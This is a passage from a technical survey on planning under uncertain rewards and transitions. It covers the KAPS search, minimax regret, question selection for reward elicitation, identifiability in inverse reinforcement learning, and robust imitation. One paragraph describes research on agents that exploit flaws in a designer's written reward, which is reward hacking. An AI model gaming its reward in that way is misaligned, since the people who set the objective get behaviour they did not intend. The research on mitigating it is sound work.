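A group consists of all deterministic policies that take certain actions in some states and avoid certain actions in others. To bound its regret from below, KAPS solves each model separately under these restrictions and computes how much they reduce the optimal return. The largest of these reductions is a lower bound, because a single policy for all the models can't do better than a separate policy for each. To find good policies early, KAPS also averages the models' rewards and transition probabilities and solves the resulting MDP. It then splits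 the group at the undecided state that the optimal policy for this MDP visits most. Policies in one new group take that policy's action there, and policies in the other never do.

KAPS solves the running example in a few steps. With equal weights on the three rewards, the average returns are 3.67 for A, 4.67 for B and 3 for C, so KAPS evaluates B first and finds a maximum regret of 2. The policies that exclude B have a lower bound of 0, since A or C is best under each reward, so KAPS has to split them into A and C. Their bounds are 8 and 7, both above 2, so B is the best fixed choice.

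KAPS proved its answer optimal within five minutes on 9 of the 13 benchmark problems, while Ahmed and colleagues' integer program did so on only 3. KAPS also found the lowest regret of any method on 11 problems, and the integer program's regret was only 0.01 lower on the other two. The largest differences were on problems where both transitions and rewards varied. In a taxi problem with 501 states and 6 models, KAPS proved in 197 seconds that the lowest possible regret was 12.5, while the integer program's best regret was still 21.3 when time ran out.

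These results are optimal among deterministic policies. Randomising can reduce regret a great deal, as it did with A and C in the running example. Three of the nine solved problems concern machine maintenance, where only the repair and replacement costs are uncertain. A planner who allowed randomised policies could solve those three with the linear program for a short list of rewards, and the maximum regret would be no higher than under the best deterministic policy.

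KAPS can also prepare several policies when the planner will learn the true model just before deployment. In the running example, preparing both A and C brings the regret to zero, because for each reward, one of the two is best. On the benchmarks, adding a second policy reduced regret the most, and on two benchmarks it removed all regret.

### What remains out of reach

For uncertain rewards, the main obstacle is still the number of separate unknowns. None of these experiments found an exact minimax-regret policy with hundreds of independent reward intervals. The πWitness timings date from 2010 and would be shorter on a modern computer, but the number of policies grew about 600-fold between four and eight unknowns, and faster hardware can't offset that growth for long.

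When transitions are uncertain, even a problem with a short list of models can be too hard to solve to optimality. After five minutes on a disaster-rescue problem with 100 states and 20 models, KAPS had a gap of 14% between the best regret it had found and its lower bound. On slippery grids with 36, 49 and 64 cells and five possible layouts of holes, the gaps were 6%, 16% and 20%. The smallest of these grids has 4³⁶ deterministic policies, or about 5 × 10²¹, so the search depends on good bounds. Solving each layout separately gives a weak bound when every layout has a safe route but no route is safe in all of them.

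The problem is harder still when the transition probabilities range over a polytope. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026) prove in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes* that even checking whether a given policy's maximum regret is below a threshold is hard. Listing the polytope's corners no longer works, because the worst case may lie between them. In one of the paper's examples, a single transition probability can take any value from 0 to 1, and one policy's return exceeds another's by the most when that probability is 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54.

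## Choosing questions to ask the user

When minimax regret is large because the agent knows little about the reward, the agent can reduce it by asking the user questions, but not by using a better algorithm. Each question takes up the user's time, so the agent needs one rule for choosing questions and another for deciding when to stop, and both rules depend on whether it uses minimax regret or a percentile criterion.

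### Bound queries

In a bound query, the agent asks the user "is r(s, a) at least b?" Regan and Boutilier used these queries in their 2009 experiments because answering yes or no is easier for the user than giving a number. The agent can avoid units of reward by posing the query as a standard gamble. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 10 and b is 5. The agent asks whether the user would rather have the outcome in question for certain, or an even chance between an outcome worth 10 and one worth 0. The gamble is worth 5 on average, so preferring the certain outcome means yes. For b = 8, the chance of the better outcome would be 80%. If the user can't decide, the reward is close to b, and the agent can restrict it to a narrow interval around b.

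Users may still confuse a state's immediate reward with its long-run value, a problem that Regan and Boutilier leave open.

### Which reward to ask about

If each reward has its own interval, the agent can set b to the midpoint, so that either answer halves the interval. It still has to choose a state-action pair. Under the simpler of Regan and Boutilier's two rules, halve the largest gap, it picks the pair with the widest interval. Under the current-solution rule, it picks the pair with the highest value of

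max{f(s, a), g(s, a)} · (u(s, a) − l(s, a)),

where l and u are the bounds on the reward, f contains the frequencies of the current minimax-regret policy, and g contains those of the adversary's policy. If neither policy visits a pair, an answer about that pair can't lower the current policy's maximum regret.

Suppose that action X returns between 0 and 10, W returns between −20 and 0, and Z always returns 5. The minimax-regret policy takes X and Z with equal probability and has a maximum regret of 2.5. An agent that halves the largest gap asks about W first because it has the widest interval, although W can never be the best action. Under the current-solution rule, W scores 0 and the agent asks whether X returns at least 5. The agent takes X if the answer is yes and Z if it is no. Its regret is zero either way, even though the remaining intervals still have 25 of their original 30 units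 of width.

A maximin agent can use the same rule with the frequencies of its own policy. Here that policy always takes Z, whose reward is already known, so every question scores zero.

### When to stop

If the minimax regret is δ, the agent could gain at most δ by learning the true reward exactly. It can stop asking questions when δ falls below a threshold the user has chosen, or when a gain of δ would not justify another question. An agent that halves the largest gap needs the minimax regret only for this test, so it can save computation by running the test once every few questions.

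The maximin value doesn't provide such a test. In the example, it is 5 before any questions, and that number doesn't show that another action might return 10.

An agent with a posterior can use the expected loss of its mean-reward policy, which equals the average gain from learning the true reward. This loss is never more than the minimax regret over the same rewards, because the mean-reward policy has the lowest average regret of any policy, and the minimax-regret policy's average regret can't exceed its maximum. If X is equally likely to return anything from 0 to 10, the expected loss is 1.25, half the minimax regret. With the same questions and threshold, an agent that plans for the average therefore stops no later than one that minimises maximum regret, and may stop much earlier. However, whether it is right to stop depends on how accurate its posterior is.

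The criteria also differ on whether a question is worth asking. Suppose the agent in the running example can ask whether reward 3 is the true one. The table shows the best value under each criterion, with ε = 0.25 where it applies.

| Criterion | Before asking | After a yes (probability 0.1) | After a no (probability 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 7.3 | 3 | 8.67 |
| Maximin | 3 | 3 | 6 |
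| Minimax regret | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Percentile value | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| CVaR | 3.4 | 3 | 6 |

Minimax regret falls to zero whatever the answer. The maximin guarantee might not improve, so a maximin agent that judges questions by their least helpful answer has no reason to ask. The percentile value drops from 6 to an average of 5.7, because after a yes the agent can no longer ignore reward 3. An agent that judged questions by this average would give up some return to avoid the answer, even though asking carries no penalty and the answer saves it from a return of −5. The best average return and the best CVaR can't fall this way, because each is a maximum of functions that are linear in the probabilities.

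### The 2009 experiments

Regan and Boutilier tested their rules on 20 random MDPs with 10 states, 5 actions and a discount factor of 0.95. Each of the 50 rewards had its own interval. They combined two ways of computing the policy, minimax regret and maximin, with the two rules for choosing questions. A simulated user answered every question correctly according to a true reward function. After each answer they recorded the policy's lowest possible return, its maximum regret, and its true regret, meaning its loss under the true reward.

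With minimax regret and the current-solution rule, the agent reached zero regret after fewer than 100 questions on average, or under two per reward, when the intervals still had 67.8% of their original total width. Halving the largest gap reduced the total width to 15.6% of the original but lowered regret more slowly. Across all 20 problems, the regret-guided agent asked nothing about most of the 1,000 state-action pairs and up to eight questions about a few important ones, enough to halve an interval eight times, to 1/256 of its original width.

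The true regret was close to zero after fewer than 50 questions. Roughly half of the questions were therefore needed only to prove that the policy was good, and a planner who didn't need the proof could have stopped sooner. After the first few questions, the regret-guided agent also had a higher guaranteed return than either maximin agent, even though both were maximising that return. The regret-guided agent's questions did more to raise the lower bounds that affected it.

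The second problem, allocating computing resources between servers, had 900 rewards. Maximum regret and true regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. On average, the regret-guided questions concerned 106.5 different rewards, or 12% of the total, compared with 68% for the maximin-guided ones. The agent computed regret with the relaxed method, which can understate it, so the low maximum regret doesn't prove that the policy was good. The low true regret is better evidence of that.

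These results strongly favour regret over maximin for choosing questions. None of the four procedures used a prior, so the results don't show that regret outperforms an agent with one. They also don't show how well regret works when the user's answers are mistaken.

### The expected value of information

A Bayesian agent values a question by how much the answer should improve its decision. If it plans for the average, the expected value of information is

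Σ Pr(answer) · (max over f of f · r̄ₐ) − max over f of f · r̄,

where the sum runs over the possible answers, r̄ is the current mean reward and r̄ₐ is the mean reward after the answer. In the example with X, W and Z, X and Z both average 5 at first. After a yes to "does X return at least 5?", X averages 7.5, and after a no the agent takes Z for 5. The question is worth 6.25 − 5 = 1.25. Any question about W is worth nothing.

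Mistaken answers reduce the question's value but cause no special difficulty. If the user answers wrongly 10% of the time, X averages 7 after a yes and the question is worth 1. The agent could ask again to check. However, a minimax-regret agent that trusts every answer would treat a mistaken yes as proof that X returns at least 5, and would report zero regret when its true regret could be as high as 5.

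Delage and Mannor applied this approach to the percentile criterion in 2007, for agents that can use money, time or computation to reduce their uncertainty. For uncertain rewards, they used sampling to estimate the expected value of a noisy answer about a single reward. The drop in percentile value described above does not occur with Gaussian rewards, because an answer lowers the standard deviation and leaves the mean unchanged on average. Suppose a policy collects one uncertain reward with a standard deviation of 2, and the user can estimate that reward with a standard error of 1. The user's answer lowers the standard deviation to 0.89, so with ε = 0.05 the guaranteed level rises on average by 1.645 × (2 − 0.89), or about 1.8.

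Contrary to Regan and Boutilier's objection, the percentile approach does give a bound on performance, but the bound holds with probability 1 − ε, and only if the posterior is right. A stronger objection is that the user has to estimate a reward as a number, which bound queries were meant to avoid.

An agent that looks only one question ahead can also stop asking too early. Suppose a route passes two sites, each equally likely to be worth 0 or 4, while staying at home is worth 6. The route is worth 4 on average, and learning that one site is worth 4 raises that only to 6, so asking about a single site has no value. Asking about both is worth 0.5, because there is a one-in-four chance that the route is worth 8, which is 2 more than staying at home. *Preference Construction* (2025) plans several questions ahead with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many sequences of questions and answers.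 However, it scores a sequence by how much it reduces uncertainty about the user's preferences, not by how much it improves a decision.

### Additive rewards and comparisons

When the same few concerns determine the reward everywhere, asking about one state-action pair at a time takes more questions than necessary. An additive reward is a sum of terms that each depend on one feature. In the dementia-care problem from the 2011 experiments of Regan and Boutilier, the 12 unknown values concern finishing the task, making progress, delay, and the intrusiveness of a prompt. About 12 questions reduced the upper bound on minimax regret to 20% of its initial level, and about 60 were enough to prove a policy optimal. The smaller random MDPs, with 50 state-action pairs, had needed nearly 100. Regan and Boutilier (2011) developed selection rules for additive rewards in *Eliciting Additive Reward Functions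 for Markov Decision Processes*. This reduction in questions depends on the terms being independent. If delay matters more after an intrusive prompt, this reward can't represent that.

The agent can ask the user to compare two policies instead of asking about rewards. If the user prefers the policy with frequencies f to the one with frequencies g, then (f − g) · r ≥ 0, which is another linear constraint on r. The comparison is directly about long-run value, so confusing value with reward is no longer a problem. But Regan and Boutilier consider such comparisons demanding, and trajectories may contain a lot of irrelevant detail, so they suggest showing counts of the events that matter. Weng and Zanuttini's *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* combines planning and questioning in one algorithm. The algorithm starts with only the order of the rewards,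 not their values, and a tutor helps by comparing sequences of rewards.

Some questions concern what the agent is allowed to change. In *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, Zhang, Durfee and Singh use minimax regret to choose which possible side effects to ask about. With their later method, in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, the agent instead stops asking once it has found a safe policy or proved that none exists, and it asks about as few side effects as possible.

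### Advice about actions

A user may find it easier to correct the agent than to answer its questions. In *An Experimental Study of Advice in Sequential Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Benavent and Zanuttini (2018) compared bound queries with two kinds of advice. In one, the user names the best action in a state. In the other, the user also names the outcome whose probability and value best justify the action. For instance, a driver might tell a navigation device to take the road past a canyon. If the driver gives only the action, the device might switch back to the faster road at once. If the driver adds that they hope to see the canyon, the device stays on the road until they have seen it.

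On random MDPs with 20 to 50 states, bound queries quickly lowered the maximum regret over the rewards that the agent considered possible, but did poorly on regret under the user's true reward. Advice did well on regret under the true reward, but raised the maximum regret above its level without advice. Exact minimax regret can't rise if the set of possible rewards only shrinks, so the increase must come from how the researchers computed or measured regret.

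The result still suggests that the questions that most improve the guarantee may not be the ones that most improve the policy. But the agent asked only ten questions about rewards in 13 to 33 states, and each reward had an interval of width 2,000. In the 2009 experiments, true regret became small after nearly one question per reward, so ten questions cover only the early stage of questioning.

The timing of advice mattered too. Fewer than ten pieces of best-action advice, given one at a time as the agent revised its policy, did better than an average of 17 given all at once. Advice given all at once did better on MDPs where each short route to the goal passed through a different unknown reward. On these MDPs, the selection rules seldom led the user to advise on states away from the current route, and naming the hoped-for outcomes all at once worked very well.

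### Asking about policies that might be optimal

Recent methods for learning from preferences often use neural networks, for which calculating regret exactly isn't practical. Several are still based on the idea that only uncertainty relevant to the choice of policy matters. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), the algorithm has a confidence interval for the difference in value between the two options in each comparison. Among the intervals that contain zero, it finds the one whose nearer endpoint is furthest from zero and asks the user about that comparison. It would therefore choose an interval from −3 to 3, which leaves the order open, over a wider one from 2 to 10, which already shows which option is better.

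Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, study an agent that learns from recorded behaviour and can ask a few questions about it. The theoretical version of their method collects the policies that could still be optimal, then looks for two policies, f₁ and f₂, and two plausible rewards, r₁ and r₂, that maximise

(f₁ − f₂) · (r₁ − r₂).

This is how far f₂ falls short of f₁ under r₁, plus how far f₁ falls short of f₂ under r₂. The agent therefore asks about the two policies for which the two possible wrong choices could together lose the most reward. The practical version trains several reward and value networks and applies a similar formula to pairs of recorded trajectories.

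On ten simulated robot-arm tasks, with ten questions per task, OPRIDE scored 65.3 on average, compared with 57.0 for an older method based on information gain and 30.4 for asking where the reward networks disagreed most. OPRIDE also reduces the discount factor where its value estimates vary, so the choice of questions explains only part of the difference. When the methods used the same discounting on seven tasks, asking where value estimates disagreed still helped a great deal, but asking where reward networks disagreed was no better than asking random questions. The average scores work out at 83 for OPRIDE, 57 for reward disagreement and 58 for random questions.

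*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) starts from a reward written by a designer. The user compares trajectories from the optimal policy for the current reward with trajectories from a reference policy. If another pair of possibly optimal policies differs much more in expected outcomes, the agent can ask about that pair instead. On benchmarks where agents exploit flaws in the written reward, this method took substantially fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch.

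### Questions for real people

Most of these experiments measure the number of questions, but the difficulty of each question also matters. *CRED* (2026) designs both the trajectories the user compares and the environment in which they take place. Participants in its user study found the resulting questions easier and less tiring.

In *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare the overall results of two ways of allocating donor hearts. Six measures described each result, including life years gained, survival on the waiting list and the distance that hearts travel. The 26 people who finished answered between 17 and 74 questions, with an average of 39.8. Those who gave up stopped after about 8. Real users may therefore lack the patience to give the 100 or 200 answers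 that some studies with simulated users assume.

The learned weights predicted 75.8% of the participants' answers to ten further comparisons, or 80% without the answers of "too close to call". The second figure rose to 93.6% when predictions that were wrong by only a small difference in value also counted as correct, so people's answers conflicted with the learned weights mainly on near-ties. This is a problem for bound queries, because repeated halving moves the questions closer to the true value, where mistakes are most likely. Even if only 1% of answers are wrong, the chance of at least one mistake in 100 questions is 63%, and a single mistake can exclude the true reward. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) finds that methods which cut the set of rewards without allowing for mistakes are highly vulnerable to them. Zilberstein and colleagues allow each answer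 a margin of error, which protects the true weights from small mistakes but makes each answer less informative.

In simulations with six weights, their method needed fewer questions than minimax-regret querying. But the goal was to estimate the weights accurately, and the regret method had to be adapted to it. Regret-guided querying saves effort by skipping preferences that don't affect the current choice. The researchers want a complete estimate because donor supply, patients and clinical practice change, which changes the set of possible policies. This is a good reason to ask more questions than minimizing regret requires, since an agent that stopped with 67.8% of its uncertainty left might have to question the user again after such a change.

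For a single decision, the extra questions may add little. Measured with the participants' average weights, the current US allocation policy achieved 66% of the best value possible with hindsight, and a policy optimised for those weights achieved 95%. But a simple rule that gives each heart to the patient expected to gain the most life years achieved 92% without using the weights.

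## Learning the reward from demonstrations

An agent can also learn about a reward by watching a person do the task instead of asking questions. Researchers call this inverse reinforcement learning. Demonstrating a task is often easier than answering many questions, but some facts about the reward remain unknown no matter how many demonstrations the agent sees, and some criteria depend on those facts.

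### What an optimal demonstrator reveals

Let V(s) be the best achievable return from state s, and let gap(s, a) again be the return that the agent loses by taking action a and then acting optimally. Every reward function then satisfies

r(s, a) = V(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) − gap(s, a),

where the sum runs over next states s′.

If the demonstrator acts optimally and the agent sees what they do in every state, the demonstrated actions must have a gap of zero and the other gaps can't be negative. These are the only constraints on the reward, because any choice of V, combined with any gaps that meet them, gives a reward function under which the demonstrator is optimal. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that the reward remains almost as ambiguous if the demonstrator shows every optimal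 action instead of just one. The only additional constraint is that the remaining gaps are above zero.

The rewards that fit an optimal demonstrator form a cone, meaning that any positive multiple of one also fits. The zero reward fits too, since every policy is optimal under it. Scaling a reward scales every regret by the same factor, so a policy's maximum regret over the cone is either zero or infinite.

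Copying the demonstrator has zero regret in the MDP where the demonstrations took place. But the agent mainly needs a reward function for situations where it can't copy, such as a different road or a tighter budget. Usually no single policy is optimal in those situations under every reward in the cone, so every policy has infinite maximum regret. For this reason, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) note in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* that methods based on worst-case regret must restrict the rewards to a bounded set. Maximin fails even in the original MDP, because a reward of minus a million for every action fits any behaviour, and so does minus a billion, so no policy can guarantee a minimum return.

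### Choosing a scale

Some methods limit each reward or weight to between −1 and 1. Others fix the length of the weight vector, or make the absolute values of the weights add up to 1. The choice of constraint can change the decision.

Suppose a driver's reward is w₁ for each minute saved plus w₂ for each quiet street. The driver preferred a route that saved 2 more minutes to one with 1 more quiet street, so 2w₁ ≥ w₂. Between two equally fast routes, the driver took the quieter one, so w₂ ≥ 0. The agent must choose between route X, which saves 4 more minutes, and route Y, which has 7 more quiet streets. The reward of X minus the reward of Y is 4w₁ − 7w₂.

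| Convention | Maximum regret of X | Maximum regret of Y | Fixed choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each weight is between −1 and 1 | 5 | 4 | Y |
| The weight vector has length 1 | 4.47 | 4 | Y |
| Absolute weights add up to 1 | 3.33 | 4 | X |

Y does worst when quiet streets are worthless, and X does worst when a quiet street is worth two minutes. All three conventions give weights of (1, 0) when quiet streets are worthless. When a quiet street is worth two minutes, the first convention in the table gives (0.5, 1), but the last gives only (0.33, 0.67). The driver's behaviour gives no reason to prefer either convention. An agent that can randomise has a milder form of the same problem, since it takes X with probability 0.44 under one convention and 0.55 under the other.

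Lazzati and Metelli object that nobody knows what bias the usual limits of −1 and 1 introduce. The bias is easy to see in this example because it favours whichever concern gets the larger total weight, but it would be much harder to see with dozens of separate rewards.

### Constants that demonstrations can't reveal

The mistakes people make in demonstrations are informative about the reward. A common model, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the demonstrator takes action a in state s with probability proportional to exp(β Q(s, a)), where Q(s, a) is the return from taking a and then acting optimally. A higher β means fewer mistakes. Since Q(s, a) = V(s) − gap(s, a) and V(s) is the same for every action, V(s) cancels and the probability is proportional to exp(−β gap(s, a)).

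If β = 10 and the demonstrator chooses the better of two actions 90% of the time, the gap between the actions' values is ln(9)/10, or about 0.22. With β = 1, it would be about 2.2. A noisy demonstrator with a known β therefore reveals the size of every gap, which a perfect demonstrator does not. If β is unknown, the noisy demonstrator's choices determine the gaps only up to a common scale factor.

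But V remains unknown in either case. To see what this means for the criteria, multiply the formula for r(s, a) by a policy's frequencies and add up over all state-action pairs. The flow constraints simplify the terms in V and leave

f · r = Σ p₀(s) V(s) − Σ f(s, a) gap(s, a).

The first sum is the same for every policy, and the second is the policy's regret. Unlimited demonstrations from a noisy demonstrator with a known β therefore determine every policy's regret in that MDP, but not any policy's return.

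Changing V while keeping the gaps is called potential-based shaping. A designer picks a number Φ(s) for each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for each move from s to s′. This lowers every policy's return by the same amount, Σ p₀(s) Φ(s). Skalse and colleagues prove that when rewards depend only on the state and action, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator's behavior determines the reward up to shaping. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends a similar result to infinite state spaces and adds that the reward is also undetermined wherever the demonstrator never goes. According to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), shaping and rescaling together amount to changing the zero point and unit of the return.

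Designers can make such changes without noticing. With γ = 0.9, one designer might give a reward of −0.1 on every step until a task is finished, while another gives 0.9 on the last step and 0 on all others. Every policy's return is 1 higher under the second scheme, so any demonstrator would behave the same way under both.

To illustrate the effect on each criterion, suppose two rewards are equally likely after the demonstrations. The agent can take a shortcut, a detour or the demonstrator's route, which isn't the best choice under either reward. In the last column, reward 2 is 20 higher for all three choices. This change is a case of shaping, so no demonstration could distinguish the two versions of reward 2.

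| Route | Reward 1 | Reward 2 | Reward 2, raised by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Detour | 6 | 5 | 25 |
| Demonstrator's route | 7 | 3 | 23 |

With ε = 0.25, the percentile value and the CVaR of a policy both equal its lower return, so percentile and CVaR agents make the same choices as a maximin agent. All three take the detour with the original reward 2 and the shortcut with the raised version. With either version, a minimax-regret agent takes the shortcut with probability 4/9 and the detour otherwise, while an agent that plans for the average takes the detour.

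In practice, the form of the reward usually fixes the constants. If the reward is a weighted sum of a few features, most shaped versions of it can't be written that way, so the agent never considers them. The choice of features therefore fixes constants that the demonstrations leave undetermined, and raw-return criteria depend on that choice.

Even perfect knowledge of regret in one environment may be useless in another with different transition probabilities. Suppose an action leads to a hill or a valley with equal probability, and the reward depends on which. Demonstrations can reveal the average of the two rewards, say 5. If the same action always leads to the hill in a new environment, its reward there could be 0, 10 or any other number. Skalse and colleagues prove that the reward is undetermined in this way for every state-action pair whose transitions have changed.

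### Learning a posterior from demonstrations

The Bayesian method of Ramachandran and Amir multiplies a prior over rewards by the probability of the demonstrated actions under each reward. Brown and colleagues used this method with β = 10. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the current feature weights, rescales them to length 1, solves the MDP for the new reward and computes the probability of the demonstrations under that reward. It accepts or rejects the change according to that probability. After discarding the first 500 samples, it keeps every fifth one. These samples can be used directly in the linear program for CVaR or in a search for the policy with the best percentile value.

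The tail of the posterior again depends mostly on the prior. Suppose that a demonstrator walks around a red patch of floor. If entering it would lose 0.5, the model with β = 10 predicts that the demonstrator avoids it 99.3% of the time. If entering it would be a disaster, the prediction is 100%. Ten demonstrations of avoiding the patch therefore raise the odds of disaster relative to the small loss by a factor of only 1.07. The posterior probability of disaster, to which CVaR is especially sensitive, comes almost entirely from the prior.

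A planner could guard against a wrong prior by considering every distribution near the posterior, as in *Risk-Averse MDPs under Reward Ambiguity*. But in that paper, Ruan and colleagues chose how large to make the set of distributions by testing it on observed rewards, which demonstrations don't provide.

A uniform prior doesn't avoid the problem. Lazzati and Metelli point out that if each reward is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, some policies are more likely to be optimal than others. Suppose the agent can either stop or continue, for zero reward, to a second state with two actions. The rewards for stopping and for the two later actions follow this prior. Without discounting, each of the three is the highest with probability 1/3. But two deterministic policies stop at once, differing only in the action they would take in the second state. Each is optimal with probability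 1/6, while each policy that continues is optimal with probability 1/3.

One proposal is to use priors under which every deterministic policy is equally likely to be optimal, and then plan for the average of the rewards that fit the demonstrations. A formula gives this average without sampling. But it isn't obvious that the new priors are more neutral. In the example, stopping would have a probability of 1/2 instead of 1/3 only because the count of policies includes a choice that the agent never makes if it stops.

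Sampling is also slow, because the algorithm has to solve an MDP for every proposed reward. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* avoids this by learning a Gaussian distribution over Q instead. Each Q gives a reward in one step,

r(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) max over a′ of Q(s′, a′),

whereas going from a reward to Q means solving the MDP. The method learned from raw pixels in two Atari games, which no Bayesian method had done before. The researchers recommend training it on some data from outside the demonstrations as well, since uncertainty matters most in places the demonstrator didn't visit.

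### Competing with the demonstrator

An agent can also use a demonstration as a standard to beat. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, with weights that are non-negative and add up to 1. The designer has to define each feature so that more of it is better. If μ(f) lists the expected discounted total of each feature under a policy f, and μ_E lists the demonstrator's totals, the agent solves

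max over f of ( min over w of w · (μ(f) − μ_E) ).

This applies maximin to the agent's margin over the demonstrator. The best guaranteed margin is never negative, because the agent can copy the demonstrator and get a margin of zero under every w.

Their algorithm plays the game in rounds:

1. Give every feature the same weight.
2. Find the best policy for the current weights.
3. Reduce the weights of the features on which this policy does best relative to the demonstrator, so that the others count for more.
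4. Repeat the last two steps many times, then pick one of the policies found at random and follow it throughout.

The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features. But with three features, γ = 0.9 and returns between −10 and 10, the bound requires about 8,600 demonstrations to guarantee an error below 1 with 95% probability, even if every other step is exact.

They tested the algorithm in a simple driving simulator with features for speed, avoiding collisions and staying on the road. The table compares it with Abbeel and Ng's earlier algorithm, which tries to match the demonstrator's feature totals. Rates are per second.

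| Demonstrator | Demonstrator's driving | Matching algorithm | Syed and Schapire's algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast, ignores collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions | Fast, 1.1 collisions | Fast, 0.5 collisions |
| Slow, tries to crash | Slow, 2.23 collisions, off the road 8 times | Same as demonstrator | Medium speed, no collisions, stays on the road |
| None | – | – | Medium speed, no collisions, stays on the road |

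The improvement over the demonstrator comes entirely from knowing which features are good. If the designer is unsure about a feature and lists both it and its negative, the adversary can penalise a departure from the demonstrator in either direction. Syed and Schapire show that doing this for every feature reduces the guaranteed margin to zero, so the agent goes back to copying the demonstrator.

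The method uses the demonstrator as a benchmark but learns nothing about the reward from the demonstrations. If a driver keeps trying to crash, the driver's reward presumably favors crashing, but the algorithm never considers that reward. Brown and colleagues similarly object that the adversary can choose a reward that completely contradicts the demonstrator's behavior. The benchmark can also make the agent drive worse. With no demonstrator, the agent avoided every collision, but with the fast demonstrator it crashed once every two seconds. The rewards it had to guard against included one for speed alone, under which any slower policy would have done worse than the demonstrator.

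### Baseline regret and regret against the best policy

The margin over the demonstrator is baseline regret with the sign reversed. Shaping adds the same unknown constant to both returns, so the constant cancels in the margin, whether the planner applies maximin, a percentile or CVaR to it. The constant depends on where an episode starts, so it cancels fully only if the agent and the demonstrator have the same starting distribution.

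Subtracting the best achievable return would also cancel the constant, but it can lead to a different policy. In the example with three routes, suppose an agent takes the shortcut with probability x and the detour otherwise. Its return minus the demonstrator's is 4x − 1 under reward 1 and 2 − 5x under reward 2.

| Criterion | Probability of the shortcut | Lowest margin over the demonstrator | Maximum regret |
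|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline regret | 1/3 | 0.33 | 2.67 |
| Regret against the best policy | 4/9 | −0.22 | 2.22 |

The minimax-regret agent comes closer to the best policy in the worst case but does worse than the demonstrator under reward 2. The baseline agent beats the demonstrator under both rewards, which neither the shortcut nor the detour does alone. Petrik and colleagues give a similar example with uncertain transitions, in which only a randomised policy is guaranteed to improve on the baseline.

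The two kinds of regret are equal if the demonstrator is optimal under every candidate reward. They differ when the demonstrator makes mistakes or when the new task allows a better policy than the demonstrator's. A hospital with a tolerable treatment policy would have good reason to insist that a new policy never do worse. But if the demonstrator is poor, an agent can do well on baseline regret and still achieve far less than it could have.

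Baseline regret also works better when the scale of the reward is unknown. Over an unbounded cone of rewards, maximum regret against the best policy is infinite unless one policy is optimal for every reward in the cone, but an agent that can follow the demonstrator's policy can always get a baseline regret of zero by doing so. The scale still affects which improvement the agent chooses. For example, doubling all the returns under reward 2 changes the probability of the shortcut from 1/3 to 5/14.

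### Experiments with learned rewards

In 2020, Brown and colleagues compared several of these methods on a small grid of white and red cells with unknown costs. The agent saw one demonstration, which kept to white cells on its way to an exit. The demonstration didn't show what to do from the top right of the grid, where the shortest way out crossed red cells. Brown and colleagues drew 2,000 reward functions from the posterior and set ε = 0.05.

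| Method | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Best average return | Takes a shortcut through red cells |
| CVaR of the return | Takes a shortcut through one red cell at the far right |
| CVaR of the margin over the demonstrator | Avoids red cells completely |
| Worst-case margin (a later version of Syed and Schapire's method) | Avoids red cells but moves partly at random and may be slow to leave |
| Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning | Moves partly at random, sometimes through red cells or away from the exit |

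Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning matches the demonstrator's feature totals while keeping behaviour as random as possible.

The two CVaR policies differ because of the constants. If white cells have very low rewards, every route has a low return, so such reward functions fill the tail of the raw return and the agent leaves quickly through a red cell. But the demonstrator also crossed white cells, so its return is low under the same reward functions. Subtracting the demonstrator's return leaves a tail made up mostly of reward functions under which red is much worse than white, so the agent avoids red.

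Brown and colleagues report that both CVaR policies clearly outperformed the worst-case and maximum entropy methods, but the test favoured the CVaR policies because it scored every policy on the same posterior that the CVaR agents had optimised. They had also changed the worst-case method to allow weights of either sign, since they didn't want to assume which features were good. Syed and Schapire had shown that this change removes the method's ability to improve on the demonstrator. The comparison with the mean-reward policy is fairer, but it mainly confirms that optimising the tail improves performance there.

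*Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to continuous states and actions. Its algorithm runs the current policy, scores each run under every sampled reward, finds the rewards in the tail, and adjusts the policy to do better under those. This takes more computation than ordinary training but no extra runs. With ambiguous demonstrations, the algorithm outperformed leading imitation methods. Those methods each used a single reward or none, so the result supports keeping a posterior over rewards more than it supports using CVaR.

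*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) examines how much uncertainty about the reward remains after combining several kinds of feedback. In one test, a simulated person called Alice values three objects on a road at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. The agent receives one demonstration, two comparisons between policies and three between trajectories, all consistent with these values, and has to estimate how much Alice prefers always steering right to always steering left. The true difference in return is 0.39, but the rewards that fit the feedback give differences from −0.62 to 1.02.

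The algorithm reports the midpoint, 0.2, which can be wrong by at most 0.82. Picking an arbitrary reward that fits the feedback, as most methods do, could give an error of up to 1.64. The midpoint halves the largest possible error on any problem, so the width of the range is more informative than this comparison. The range is wide enough to include zero, so the agent still couldn't tell which policy Alice preferred, even with only three unknown values and six pieces of correct feedback.

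## Value against regret in training on imperfect rewards

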